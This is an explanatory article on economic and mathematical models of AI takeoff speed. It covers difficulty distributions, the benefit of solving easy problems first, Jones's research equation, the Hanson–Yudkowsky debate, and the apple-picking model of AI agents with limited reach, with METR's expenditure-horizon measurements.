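# Models of AI takeoff speed based on task difficulty distributions

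## AI progress as many problems of unequal difficulty

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from one level of ability, often that of a human professional, to a much higher one, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Some economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate this speed by treating AI progress as the solving of many separate problems of unequal difficulty. If AI solves the easy ones first, progress slows unless its ability grows faster than the difficulty of the problems that remain. Takeoff speed then depends almost entirely on how many hard problems there are and how hard they get.

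### Takeoff and the feedback loop

Definitions of takeoff differ in where they place its start and end. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, compares two of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff means growth of about 19 percent a year. The two measures can give different results, because AI might improve rapidly inside a laboratory that has released nothing. A takeoff speed therefore means little unless its author specifies both endpoints,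 for example from AI that can do a fifth of the work in AI research to AI that can do all of it.

A fast takeoff is conceivable because of a feedback loop in which AI helps with AI research, the research yields better AI, and the better AI helps more. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives a small example from Google. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models, found a 23 percent speed-up for a piece of code that Google uses to train Gemini.

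In theory, an AI that improves itself can speed up very quickly. The online essay *takeoff speed simple asymptotics in a toy model* quotes an example in which an AI starts out making forty breakthroughs a year, each of which makes it 10 percent faster. The first comes after nine days, the second about eight days later, and the third after another seven and a half. If the series continues, all the gaps add up to about a hundred days, so an AI that started on January 1 would hit whatever physical limit applies before the middle of April. But that total holds only if every breakthrough takes the same amount of work. If each takes 10 percent more work than the one before, the gaps stay at nine days for as long as the breakthroughs last.

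### What one number for intelligence leaves out

The example tracks only the AI's speed. Cunningham and Shetty point out that most models of AI research similarly reduce the state of knowledge to one number, so shallow and deep improvements count the same. They illustrate the problem with apple picking. A person and a short robot have each picked four apples, so their counts are equal. But the robot's apples all came from the low branches, and a growing share of the apples left on its tree are out of its reach.

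A single score for intelligence measures how far an AI has come, but not how many problems remain or how much harder they are than the last ones solved. Studying these requires a list of problems and a measure of difficulty, and "problem" and "difficulty" can each be defined in more than one way.

A problem's difficulty can mean the effort it demands or the least ability that can solve it. Checking ten thousand entries in a data file takes weeks, but any careful clerk can do it, and ten clerks finish sooner. Finding the key idea of a mathematical proof might take the right mathematician an afternoon, while a hundred beginners never find it. The distinction matters for takeoff because a laboratory can overcome the first kind of difficulty by running more copies of the AI it already has. More copies don't help with the second kind, so the laboratory has to wait for a better system. Cunningham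 and Shetty's robot faces the second kind, since it can search the low branches forever without getting any taller.

The items on the list also differ in whether they recur. Once researchers find a better way to set the learning rate (the size of the steps by which a neural network adjusts itself in training), every later training run benefits, whereas debugging is needed every week. Below, a *problem* is something that stays solved, and a *task* is a kind of work that research or production needs repeatedly. An AI that can debug is as helpful next month as this month, but an AI that can solve the easier half of a field's open problems can contribute nothing more after solving them until someone improves it.

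Difficulty also depends on who is doing the task. A pocket calculator can easily multiply two twelve-digit numbers, which is laborious for a person. Sarma and colleagues describe a field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the AI's range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. The researchers who ran the experiment called this boundary a "jagged technological frontier". Cunningham and Shetty account for the jaggedness by defining a low apple as one that the agent can pick. This definition is consistent, but it gives no way to tell in advance which apples are low. The alternative is to rank tasks by how long they take people. The *time horizon* uses this ranking, and is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes in 50% of attempts. The ranking is available in advance, but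 it may not match the order of difficulty for an AI.

### Distributions, tails and tasks that need each other

Suppose someone ranks all the problems or tasks in a field by difficulty. The *difficulty distribution* gives the share of them at or below each level of difficulty. Solving them in *easiest-first order* means working up the ranking, either because researchers choose to or because anyone who tries the problems solves the easy ones sooner. An AI system's *reach*, written *h*, is the difficulty of the hardest item it can do. When the items are tasks, the *human-only share* is the share above *h*, which AI cannot yet do. If 85 percent of the tasks in a laboratory lie at or below *h*, the human-only share is 15 percent.

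How fast that share shrinks depends on the upper end of the distribution, called its tail. Adult height has a thin tail, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. If difficulty were distributed like height, an AI that could do most tasks would be close to doing all of them. Other quantities, such as wealth and city size, have a *Pareto tail*, in which a few cases are enormous. If difficulty has a Pareto tail, the share of tasks harder than *x* falls as *x* to the power minus *k*, where *k* is the *tail index*. A smaller *k* means more very hard tasks. The table shows this for a thousand tasks whose difficulty follows a Pareto tail, starting at one day for the easiest.

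| Tail index *k* | Tasks longer than 10 days | Longer than 100 days | Longer than 1,000 days | Growth in reach that cuts the human-only share from 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | about 3-fold |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 316 | 100 | 32 | 100-fold |

If an AI's reach doubles every six months, the last column comes to about ten months for a *k* of 2, twenty months for a *k* of 1 and forty months for a *k* of 0.5. The AI improves at the same pace in each case, but the time it takes to go from 90 percent of tasks to 99 percent varies by a factor of four.

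Even a small share of tasks that only humans can do may limit total output, because tasks often depend on each other. A market report needs both data and writing, so a firm whose AI can do unlimited writing can still produce only as many sound reports as it has data for. Economists call such tasks complementary. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, the scarcest task limits total output. For example, if the firm starts with equal amounts of data work and writing and σ is 0.5, ten times as much writing raises output by about 82 percent, and unlimited writing can only double it. When σ is above one, there is no such ceiling.

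Research also consists, at least in part, of many problems of unequal difficulty. *Why AI may not foom*, an early essay on the forum LessWrong ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff), breaks a programmer's work into subtasks such as choosing a feature, recalling how the code works, writing, testing and finding the cause of a bug. If searching through the code takes 5 percent of the programmer's time, a tool that makes the search instantaneous speeds up the whole job by about 5 percent. A tenfold gain requires improving nearly all of the subtasks, including the one that is hardest to improve.

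### Two old intuitions

The idea of an intelligence explosion dates to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at all intellectual activities "could design even better machines". He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

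In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the argument into a quantitative question by asking what return an AI gets when it uses its thinking to become better at thinking. He compared this process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. While each neutron led on average to fewer than one new neutron, the reaction rose a little and levelled off. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down. By analogy, Yudkowsky distinguished a "fizzle", where returns are too low to keep the process going, a "combustion", where AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and an explosion.

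His case for high returns drew on evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to find. He himself called this version of the argument heavily oversimplified. *Why AI may not foom* adds an objection that seems right. Evolution could also enlarge the brain, pack its neurons more densely and fuel it with cooked food, whereas an AI confined to its existing hardware can improve only its software. The fossil record is therefore weak evidence about how fast software problems get harder.

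Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known skeptic of an intelligence explosion. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) ranks the world's possible investment projects from best to worst and assumes that investors take the best first. It also illustrates how complementary tasks limit progress with the example of electricity. Even if generating it cost almost nothing, the effect on the economy would at first be minor, because most of the price covers delivery to the customer. Taking the best projects first tends to lower returns, but better technology makes the remaining projects more attractive, and Hanson left open which effect is larger.

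In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s to help build better ones, and demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If tools that improve tools were enough, Engelbart's group should have pulled far ahead of others, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools take "thousands of small insights", which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because little of the team's output made the team itself more productive, and that an AI rewriting its own mind would have a much tighter loop.

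Hanson kept to his position in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), citing research on innovation that finds most of the value comes from many small advances. In a 2016 book, he gave fifteen reasons against a sudden explosion. One was that sixty years of AI research had shown that overall design matters only modestly. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* and agreed with a reader that the works it cites support weaker claims than the ones it makes.

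Hanson was mainly attacking the idea that one small team could overtake the rest of the world, and for that purpose it is enough that AI requires many innovations. This doesn't show that takeoff will be slow, because AI systems that gained from each solution would solve ten thousand equally hard problems faster and faster. For progress to slow, the later problems must also be harder. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, developed this point by comparing machine design to chess, where extra computing power yields smaller and smaller improvements. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it rises barely faster than a straight line. The post presents this only as plausible, but a plausible counterexample is enough to undermine Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur.

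Examples could not settle the dispute, and Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns so that it could be proved wrong by historical evidence. Models of takeoff based on difficulty are attempts to do that. Most of them use *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it; twice the chips and software twice as efficient give four times as much. The disputed quantity is the *returns to research*, *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. *Why AI may not foom* describes the same quantity by ranking possible improvements by gain per unit of labour and dividing the list into stretches that each double software quality. If every stretch takes twice the labour of the one before, *r* is one, and an AI that does all its own research improves at a steady exponential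 rate. If the labour less than doubles, *r* is above one and the result is *self-sustaining acceleration*, AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing hardware. If the labour more than doubles, the AI still improves itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

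## What solving the easiest problems first does to the pace

Suppose a laboratory works through a list of problems one at a time. The *n*th problem has difficulty *d(n)*, the number of months it would take at the laboratory's starting speed. By then, earlier solutions have raised research speed to *s(n)* times the starting speed, so the problem takes *d(n)*/*s(n)* months. For example, a problem of difficulty 4 takes two months at double the starting speed. Because difficulty here measures only effort, the model assumes that enough work solves any problem, which is false for agents that can't solve some problems however long they work.

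### The condition for acceleration

Effort grows by a factor of *d(n+1)*/*d(n)* from one problem to the next, and speed grows by a factor of *s(n+1)*/*s(n)*. The time per problem shrinks, and progress accelerates, only if speed grows by the larger factor.

Suppose a laboratory has three problems that would take 1, 4 and 16 months at its starting speed, and it solves the easiest first. If each solution doubles research speed, the problems take 1, 2 and 4 months, so the solutions come further apart even though the laboratory ends up eight times as fast as it began. If each solution quadruples speed, every problem takes one month. If each multiplies speed by eight, the times shrink to 1, 0.5 and 0.25 months.

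If that last list continued this way forever, the intervals would add up to two months, just as the gaps between the AI's 10 percent breakthroughs added up to about a hundred days. Mathematicians call infinite progress in a finite time a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, recounts a version that Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the field of AI, published in 1985. In his version, AI does the work of making computers faster, and the waits of two years, one year, half a year and so on add up to four years.

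Shrinking intervals between steps are not enough to produce a singularity. Intervals of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on become arbitrarily short, but their sum grows without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also argues that real intervals have a minimum length, because a new way of pretraining a model takes months to develop and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. With any minimum, only finitely many steps fit into a year, which rules out a singularity. A fast takeoff is still possible, because each step can multiply ability by a fixed factor, and a tenfold speed-up of today's progress would already fit a decade of progress into a year.

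### Why easiest first is fastest

Suppose three problems would take 1, 4 and 16 months at the starting speed, and each solution doubles the speed of work. The order then makes a large difference to the total time. Solving the easiest first takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 months, while solving the hardest first takes 16 + 2 + 0.25 = 18.25 months. The other four orders fall in between. If solutions did not speed up later work, every order would take 21 months.

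Solving the easiest problems first always takes the least total time if every solution gives the same boost. This follows from the rearrangement inequality, under which a sum of products is smallest when one set of numbers rises while the other falls. The total time is the sum of each *d* multiplied by 1/*s*, and 1/*s* falls with every solution, so the total is smallest when *d* rises.

Swapping adjacent problems shows that solving the easiest first takes the least total time. Suppose a problem with effort *b* comes just before an easier one with effort *a*, and that the laboratory works at speed *s* on the first of the two and at a higher speed *s′* on the second. The pair takes *b*/*s* + *a*/*s′*. In the opposite order it would take *a*/*s* + *b*/*s′*, which is shorter by (*b* − *a*)(1/*s* − 1/*s′*). Both factors are positive, so the swap saves time. It doesn't affect the time spent on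 any other problem, because the number of problems solved before each of the others stays the same. Any list that isn't in rising order of effort contains at least one such pair, so the laboratory can keep saving time by making swaps until the list is sorted.

The fastest order produces intervals of 1, 2 and 4 months between breakthroughs, which looks like a slowdown, while the slowest produces intervals of 16, 2 and 0.25 months, which looks like a takeoff. So lengthening intervals don't show that a laboratory is choosing its problems badly.

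### When a hard problem should come first

The proof fails if some solutions help more than others. Suppose only the effort-16 problem helps with the rest, and solving it multiplies speed by 100. Solving it first takes 16 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 16.05 months in total. Solving the easiest problems first takes 21 months, because the speedup comes only after all the problems are solved.

The swap argument also gives the best order when problems provide unequal boosts. A solution that multiplies speed by *m* cuts the time for all remaining work by the share 1 − 1/*m*, so a doubling saves half and a hundredfold boost saves 99 percent. The laboratory should divide this share by the problem's effort and start with the highest score. Because the share can't exceed one, a much harder problem should come first only when the easier ones add little speed. For example, if the problems with efforts of 1 and 4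 each double speed, they score 0.5 and 0.125. The effort-16 problem can't score more than 1/16, or 0.0625, so it belongs last even if its boost is unlimited. A problem that doubles speed should come before any problem that takes at least twice the effort.

The same formula appears in the economics of search. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined a searcher, Pandora, facing closed boxes that each cost something to open and contain an uncertain prize. She can keep only the best prize she finds. Weitzman proved that she should give each box a reservation price, the sure prize that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open the boxes from the highest reservation price down, and stop when she has found a prize that exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. If all the prizes are equal, she should start with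 the box that has the highest chance of success per dollar. A 50 percent chance of ending the search halves Pandora's expected remaining costs, just as doubling the laboratory's speed halves its remaining time. But the laboratory keeps every solution, so the match holds for the ordering rule and not for the rule about when to stop.

Weitzman also gave an example in which the project that looks worse should go first. A company can develop one or both of two technologies, but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20 percent chance of saving 240 and an 80 percent chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone is worth 19.7. But starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9, because a success with omega makes alpha unnecessary.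 The gain is tiny here, but the principle favours trying long shots early.

Some problems also have prerequisites. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) studies searches in which some boxes can be opened only after others. Weitzman's rule fails in these searches because a box that is expensive to open and has little in it may be the only way to reach better ones. Many research problems are like this, so the order in which they are solved can only roughly follow their difficulty.

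### Easiest first without anyone choosing it

Easy problems tend to get solved first, even though a laboratory usually doesn't know how hard a problem is until someone has solved it. This slows the pace even if the laboratory's effort stays constant. Suppose it works on a hundred problems at once. Half are easy, each with a 50 percent chance of being solved each month, and half are hard, each with a 5 percent chance. The laboratory solves about 27 problems in the first month but fewer than three in the sixth, because about 39 of the 40 problems left by then are hard.

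With many levels of difficulty, the slowdown can go on almost indefinitely. If a problem has a constant chance *λ* per month of falling, the probability that it is still unsolved after *t* months is *e* to the power −*λt*. The share of all problems still unsolved is the average of this over the different values of *λ*. If *λ* follows a gamma distribution, a standard family of distributions for positive quantities, with shape *k* and scale *θ*, the average is

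(1 + *θt*)^(−*k*).

For large *t* this falls as a power law, much more slowly than the exponential for any single problem. A problem takes an average effort of 1/*λ*, and if *λ* has a gamma distribution, this effort has a Pareto tail with the same *k* as its index.

Suppose *θ* is 1. If *k* is 1, half of the problems remain after one month, 10 percent after nine months and 1 percent after 99 months. If *k* is 0.5, 10 percent remain after 99 months and 1 percent after 9,999 months. If all problems were equally hard and half remained after one month, less than 1 percent would remain after seven months.

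These figures assume a constant research speed. If AI speeds up the work, *t* measures total effort rather than months. When *k* is 1, each tenfold cut in the unsolved share takes about ten times as much effort as the one before, so research speed has to grow about tenfold per cut for each cut to take the same amount of time.

### A measured case: repeated attempts by language models

Experimenters can observe how solving the easiest problems first affects the pace by giving a language model the same problems thousands of times. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) analyses data on Pythia, a family of small language models, which had made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. On any one problem, the chance that all attempts would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over all the problems followed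 a power law.

The exponent ranged from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. For the largest, the fitted curve implies that one attempt per problem solves about 2 percent of the problems, 100 attempts solve 47 percent and 10,000 solve 87 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, such a power law appears only if the distribution of success chances across problems follows a matching power law near zero. When difficulty is measured as effort, the exponent is the tail index *k*, so these problems have a very heavy tail. But every model attempted the same problems, and *k* was larger for the better models. The tail therefore depends on both the problems and the solver, and a better solver can make it thinner.

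These exponents can't be taken as estimates for research in general. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people who design benchmarks include a spread of difficulties on purpose, and that researchers are more likely to study data that show a striking pattern. Unlike a research team, the model also learns nothing from its failures. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that results from a fixed number of attempts per problem can't determine the success rate for more attempts, even if the benchmark has infinitely many problems, so any forecast of that rate depends on an assumed shape for the tail. Some problems may also be impossible for the model to solve, however many attempts it makes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same power law but adds a group of such problems.

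The order in which a model tries problems also matters. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to allocate a fixed number of attempts. A model that keeps trying each problem until it succeeds can use all its remaining attempts on one hard problem. In their illustration, with eight coding problems and 120 attempts, it gets stuck on the third. The model can instead try each unsolved problem once in turn, dropping those it solves. This method solves the easy problems first without any knowledge of which they are, and Meir and colleagues proved that no other way of dividing independent attempts solves more problems on average.

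The mathematics also gives a reason to doubt that progress must slow. If the pool of problems is infinitely large, a model that tries them one after another keeps solving them at a steady rate, because it always has new ones to try. Progress slows when the easy problems run out. If solutions open up new easy problems as fast as the laboratory uses up the old ones, the pace holds even if the laboratory works no faster.

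### Uniform, exponential and Pareto difficulty

The shape of the difficulty distribution determines when progress slows on a finite list of problems. The table compares lists of a thousand problems, sorted by effort. The median problem in each list takes one day at the starting speed. The last column assumes that each solution makes research 1 percent faster.

| Distribution of effort | 900th problem | 990th problem | 999th problem | When the time per problem shrinks |
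|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 days | 1.98 days | 2 days | from about the 100th problem to the end |
| Exponential | 3.3 days | 6.6 days | 10 days | from about the 105th until about 30 remain |
| Pareto, *k* = 1 | 5 days | 50 days | 500 days | from the start until about 100 remain |
| Pareto, *k* = 0.5 | 25 days | 2,500 days | 250,000 days | from the start until about 200 remain |

On the uniform list, difficulty rises by a constant amount per problem. That is a large percentage increase at first, when the problems are tiny, and a negligible one later, so a fixed percentage gain in speed eventually exceeds it. On a Pareto list, the percentage increase starts small and grows. When *m* problems remain, the next one takes more effort than the last by a fraction of about 1/(*km*). If *k* is 1, difficulty grows by 0.1 percent per problem with a thousand left, far less than the 1 percent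 gain in speed, and by about 10 percent with ten left.

Progress can therefore accelerate for a long time even when the difficulty distribution has a heavy tail, and an observer midway through the list of problems would see no sign of the coming slowdown. The slowdown matters little if the last hundred problems are minor refinements that the laboratory can ignore. But if the laboratory must solve one of them to build an AI that can do all of its research, those problems determine the takeoff speed.

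### Jones's equation

Most economic models of takeoff don't track individual problems. They use an equation from the economist Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified earlier growth models whose predictions about the effect of scale didn't fit the record of industrialized countries. In the notation that recent work on AI uses, the equation is

*dA*/*dt* = *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*).

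*A* is the level of technology, which for AI usually means the efficiency of its software, and *L* is the amount of research labour. *δ* is the productivity of a researcher. *λ* is at most one and is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The equation describes a list of problems of rising difficulty. Suppose that *λ* is 1 and that each solution raises efficiency, *A*, by 10 percent. One researcher adds *δA*^(1 − *β*) per year, so each solution takes 0.1*A* divided by *δA*^(1 − *β*), or (0.1/*δ*) · *A*^*β*, years of labour. Since each solution multiplies *A* by 1.1, the next one takes 1.1^*β* times as much labour, and the labour per solution rises exponentially with the number of problems solved. If *β* is 1, each solution takes 10 percent more labour than the last.

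If AI does all the research, the amount of labour equals effective compute. With computing power fixed, effective compute grows in proportion to *A*, so the exponent on *A* in the equation becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates if this exponent is above one, meaning *β* is less than *λ*. When *λ* is one, the returns to research *r* are 1/*β*, which gives the familiar condition that *r* must be above one. In the list with efforts of 1, 4 and 16, *β* is 2 and *r* is 0.5 if each solution doubles efficiency. If each solution multiplies efficiency by eight, *β* is 2/3 and *r* is 1.5.

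Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide the feedback into two loops. In the first, existing technology makes further improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, better software makes AI more capable, which speeds up research. Each loop has a strength, the percentage by which it raises the rate of improvement when efficiency rises by 1 percent. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the two strengths sum to more than one. The first loop has a strength of 1 − *β* in Jones's equation, so the second loop's strength must exceed *β*. Cunningham and colleagues stress that either strength can change. For example, a shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the second loop just as AI becomes good at research.

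*β* might not be constant either. Jones's equation implies an endless list with equally many problems in each tenfold range of difficulty, such as 10 to 100 days and 100 to 1,000 days. A finite list can't follow that pattern indefinitely. On the Pareto list with a *k* of 1, where each solution adds 1 percent to speed, *β* is about 0.1 with a thousand problems left, 1 with a hundred left and 10 with ten left. An accurate estimate of *β* from past research could therefore be a poor guide to future research.

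### Difficulty that comes from random search

Ideas can get harder to find even if no problem is harder than any other. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) modelled researchers who draw new production techniques at random and keep the best. The distribution of undiscovered techniques never changes, but the best technique so far keeps improving, so beating it takes more and more draws, as explained in an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994). Kortum used this to explain why the number of domestic patents in the United States had stayed roughly flat since the 1950s while the number of industrial scientists and engineers had grown dramatically.

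For steady growth, each success has to improve on the old technique by the same average percentage, and Kortum showed that this requires a Pareto distribution of quality. If the chance that a draw exceeds quality *z* is *z* to the power −2, a researcher needs about *z*² draws to beat a technique of quality *z*, so each time quality doubles, the next success takes four times as many draws. This is Jones's equation with a *β* of 2, and in general *β* equals the tail index of the quality of ideas. A heavy tail of quality helps progress because there are more brilliant ideas to find, whereas a heavy tail of difficulty means that more problems take extremely long.

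Kortum's model assumes that researchers search blindly, so nothing they find tells them where to look next. He noted that discoveries might also produce general knowledge that improves the distribution researchers draw from, but left this out for simplicity. Cunningham argues in the draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that the value of AI depends on whether researchers can learn where to look. If every possible design is an independent random draw, intelligence only helps researchers keep track of what they have already tried, and progress depends on how quickly and cheaply they can run tests. If the designs share an underlying structure, as in protein folding, a more intelligent system can speed up research by predicting which designs will work and skipping most of the tests.

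## Agents that can solve only the easier problems

The easiest-first calculation assumed that enough work solves any problem. Cunningham and Shetty drop that assumption in a model where a person and a short robot pick apples from a tree. The tree stands for one research project, such as making a language model cheaper to train, and each apple is a problem, meaning one possible improvement. People can find all the improvements, while AI agents (AI systems that work without supervision) search faster but find only those within their reach, *h*. A problem's difficulty is the least ability needed to solve it, scaled so that the hardest problem people can solve has difficulty 1.

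### What agents leave unsolved

Suppose a laboratory spends *x* on people and *y* on agents, and that people find unsolved problems at a rate of *p* per unit of spending and agents at a rate of *q*. (Cunningham and Shetty use other letters, some of which mean something else in Jones's equation.) If a share *F(h)* of the problems lies within the agents' reach, the share still unsolved is

*F(h)* · *e*^(−*px* − *qy*) + (1 − *F(h)*) · *e*^(−*px*).

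The left-hand term covers the easier problems, which both people and agents work on, and the right-hand term covers the harder ones, where only people make progress. Both terms shrink exponentially because a searcher solves a fixed fraction of the remaining problems. At a rate of 1, a unit of spending on people solves about 63 percent of the remaining problems, both easy and hard.

The table shows the share of problems left unsolved when agents can solve only the easier half, people work at a rate of 1, and agents work at a rate of 5.

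| Total spending | People only | Agents only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.277 | 76% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.66 | 52% | 52% | 43% |
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 14% | 50% | 11% |

Agents do better than people on a small budget. But no amount of spending on agents brings the unsolved share below 50 percent, so people overtake them at a budget of about 0.66. Cunningham and Shetty compare this to the tortoise and the hare, and see roughly the same pattern in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that both people and agents have attempted.

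### Agents first, then people

The best mix depends on what the next unit of spending buys. Spent on agents, it solves problems at a rate of *q* times the unsolved problems within reach. Spent on people, it solves them at a rate of *p* times all the unsolved problems. Agents are therefore the better buy as long as the problems within their reach make up more than *p*/*q* of those still unsolved. Solving for the spending at which this stops being true gives

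*y* = (1/*q*) · ln[*F(h)*(*q* − *p*) / ((1 − *F(h)*)*p*)].

In the example, *p*/*q* is one fifth and the formula gives (1/5) · ln 4, or 0.277. By then the agents have cut the easier problems from 50 percent of the original total to 12.5 percent. The harder half is untouched, so 62.5 percent of the original problems remain, and the agents can solve exactly a fifth of those. All further spending should go to people. They solve easy and hard problems in equal proportion, so the fraction the agents can solve stays at a fifth and the agents never become worth using again.

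The order of spending doesn't change the final result, because the equation contains only the totals, but spending on agents first makes progress come sooner. Even if agents work five times as fast as people per unit of spending, the laboratory should not use them at all if they can solve fewer than a fifth of the problems.

Once agents are reasonably fast, the share of problems within their reach also matters much more than their speed. Agents ten times as fast as those in the example would stop with 51 percent of the problems left instead of 62.5 percent. Agents with the original speed but three quarters of the problems within reach would stop with 31 percent left. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models and employs both Cunningham and Shetty, reviewed ways of measuring agents. The review cites one study in which newer models had improved mainly in reach and reliability,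 and another that also found gains in efficiency.

### A jump with each generation of models

After the agents stop, people again remove 63 percent of the remaining problems per unit of spending. For 0.277 units, the agents have done work that would have cost people 0.47. In the apple-picking model, a generation of agents therefore provides a single jump in progress. Most other models of AI research imply a lasting acceleration, because in them AI either multiplies researchers' productivity or replaces researchers with a growing number of equally able machines.

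Even agents that cost nothing and had unlimited time could do only a limited amount of work. They would leave a share 1 − *F(h)* of the problems unsolved. People working at a rate of 1 could reach the same point with ln[1/(1 − *F(h)*)] units of work, which is 0.69 units if half of the problems are within the agents' reach, 2.3 units for 90 percent and 4.6 units for 99 percent. If difficulty has a Pareto tail, each doubling of the agents' reach adds about 0.69*k* units, so the increase is small when the tail is heavy (a small *k*).

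Progress jumps again when a better generation of agents arrives. Suppose the new agents can solve three quarters of the original problems instead of half. They can solve 60 percent of the problems still unsolved, and by the time they stop being the better buy, they have halved the unsolved share. If the next generation again halves the share of problems out of reach, the unsolved share halves again. Each of these jumps is worth 0.69 units of human work. If people do one unit a year and a generation like this arrives every year, the jumps raise the average pace by about 70 percent for as long as they continue. Whether agents bring a single jump or a lasting speed-up therefore depends on how regularly new generations arrive and how many more problems each can solve. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth, partly because developers release models so often. They also quote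 the mathematician Terence Tao on AI and unsolved mathematical problems. He expects that "a few more will be breached" after the next big advance in models.

### Why two agents are not worth two people

Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running the agent twice may not double the gain. In the example above, people and agents make equal progress when each spends 0.66. When both budgets are doubled, people leave 27 percent of the problems unsolved and agents leave 50 percent, because the second agent searches branches where the first left little to find.

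*Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) uses the crossing point to measure an agent's ability. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it makes as much progress as a person with the same budget. In the model, the horizon depends on who worked on the project before. Earlier work by people removes easy and hard problems in proportion, so the horizon stays at 0.66. Earlier work by agents removes only easy problems, so the horizon of an identical agent falls to about 0.39 after agents have spent 0.1 and to zero after they have spent 0.277, even though the agent's ability has not changed.

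The claim about earlier human work assumes that people find hard problems as quickly as easy ones. This is doubtful, since people tend to solve easy problems first even without deliberately choosing them. If people found the easier half twice as fast as the harder half, one unit of their work would lower the fraction of the remaining problems that the agents can solve from 50 to 27 percent. An agent would then score worse on any project that people had worked on for a long time.

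METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model to put the cost of human labour at very roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. It then gave agents built on six models up to $10,000 each for AI use and computing. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress. The others had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Their progress mostly followed the L-shaped curve that the apple-picking model predicts, with quick early gains and then very little. Opus 4.8, which had the longest horizon, made training only about 1.5 percent faster.

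The dollar figures are sensitive to how much money people need for a 1 percent improvement. At $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 drops from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. The code also contained some improvements that agents had already found, which should shorten the horizon. METR tried starting from a much older version of the code, but found signs that the models had seen later solutions in training, so the prediction about earlier work remains untested there.

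Cunningham and Shetty's estimates are even looser. In one passage, they estimate that agents in March 2026 could contribute the equivalent of about a week of professional work to an optimization project, and in another, around a month. Either estimate would soon be out of date. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows that, on a version of the speedrun that concerns the training algorithm, GPT-5.5 closed 8.1 percent of the gap to the human record and the newer Fable 5 closed 81.7 percent. Once agents beat people at every budget, the curves no longer cross, so there is no expenditure horizon.

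### What the model leaves out

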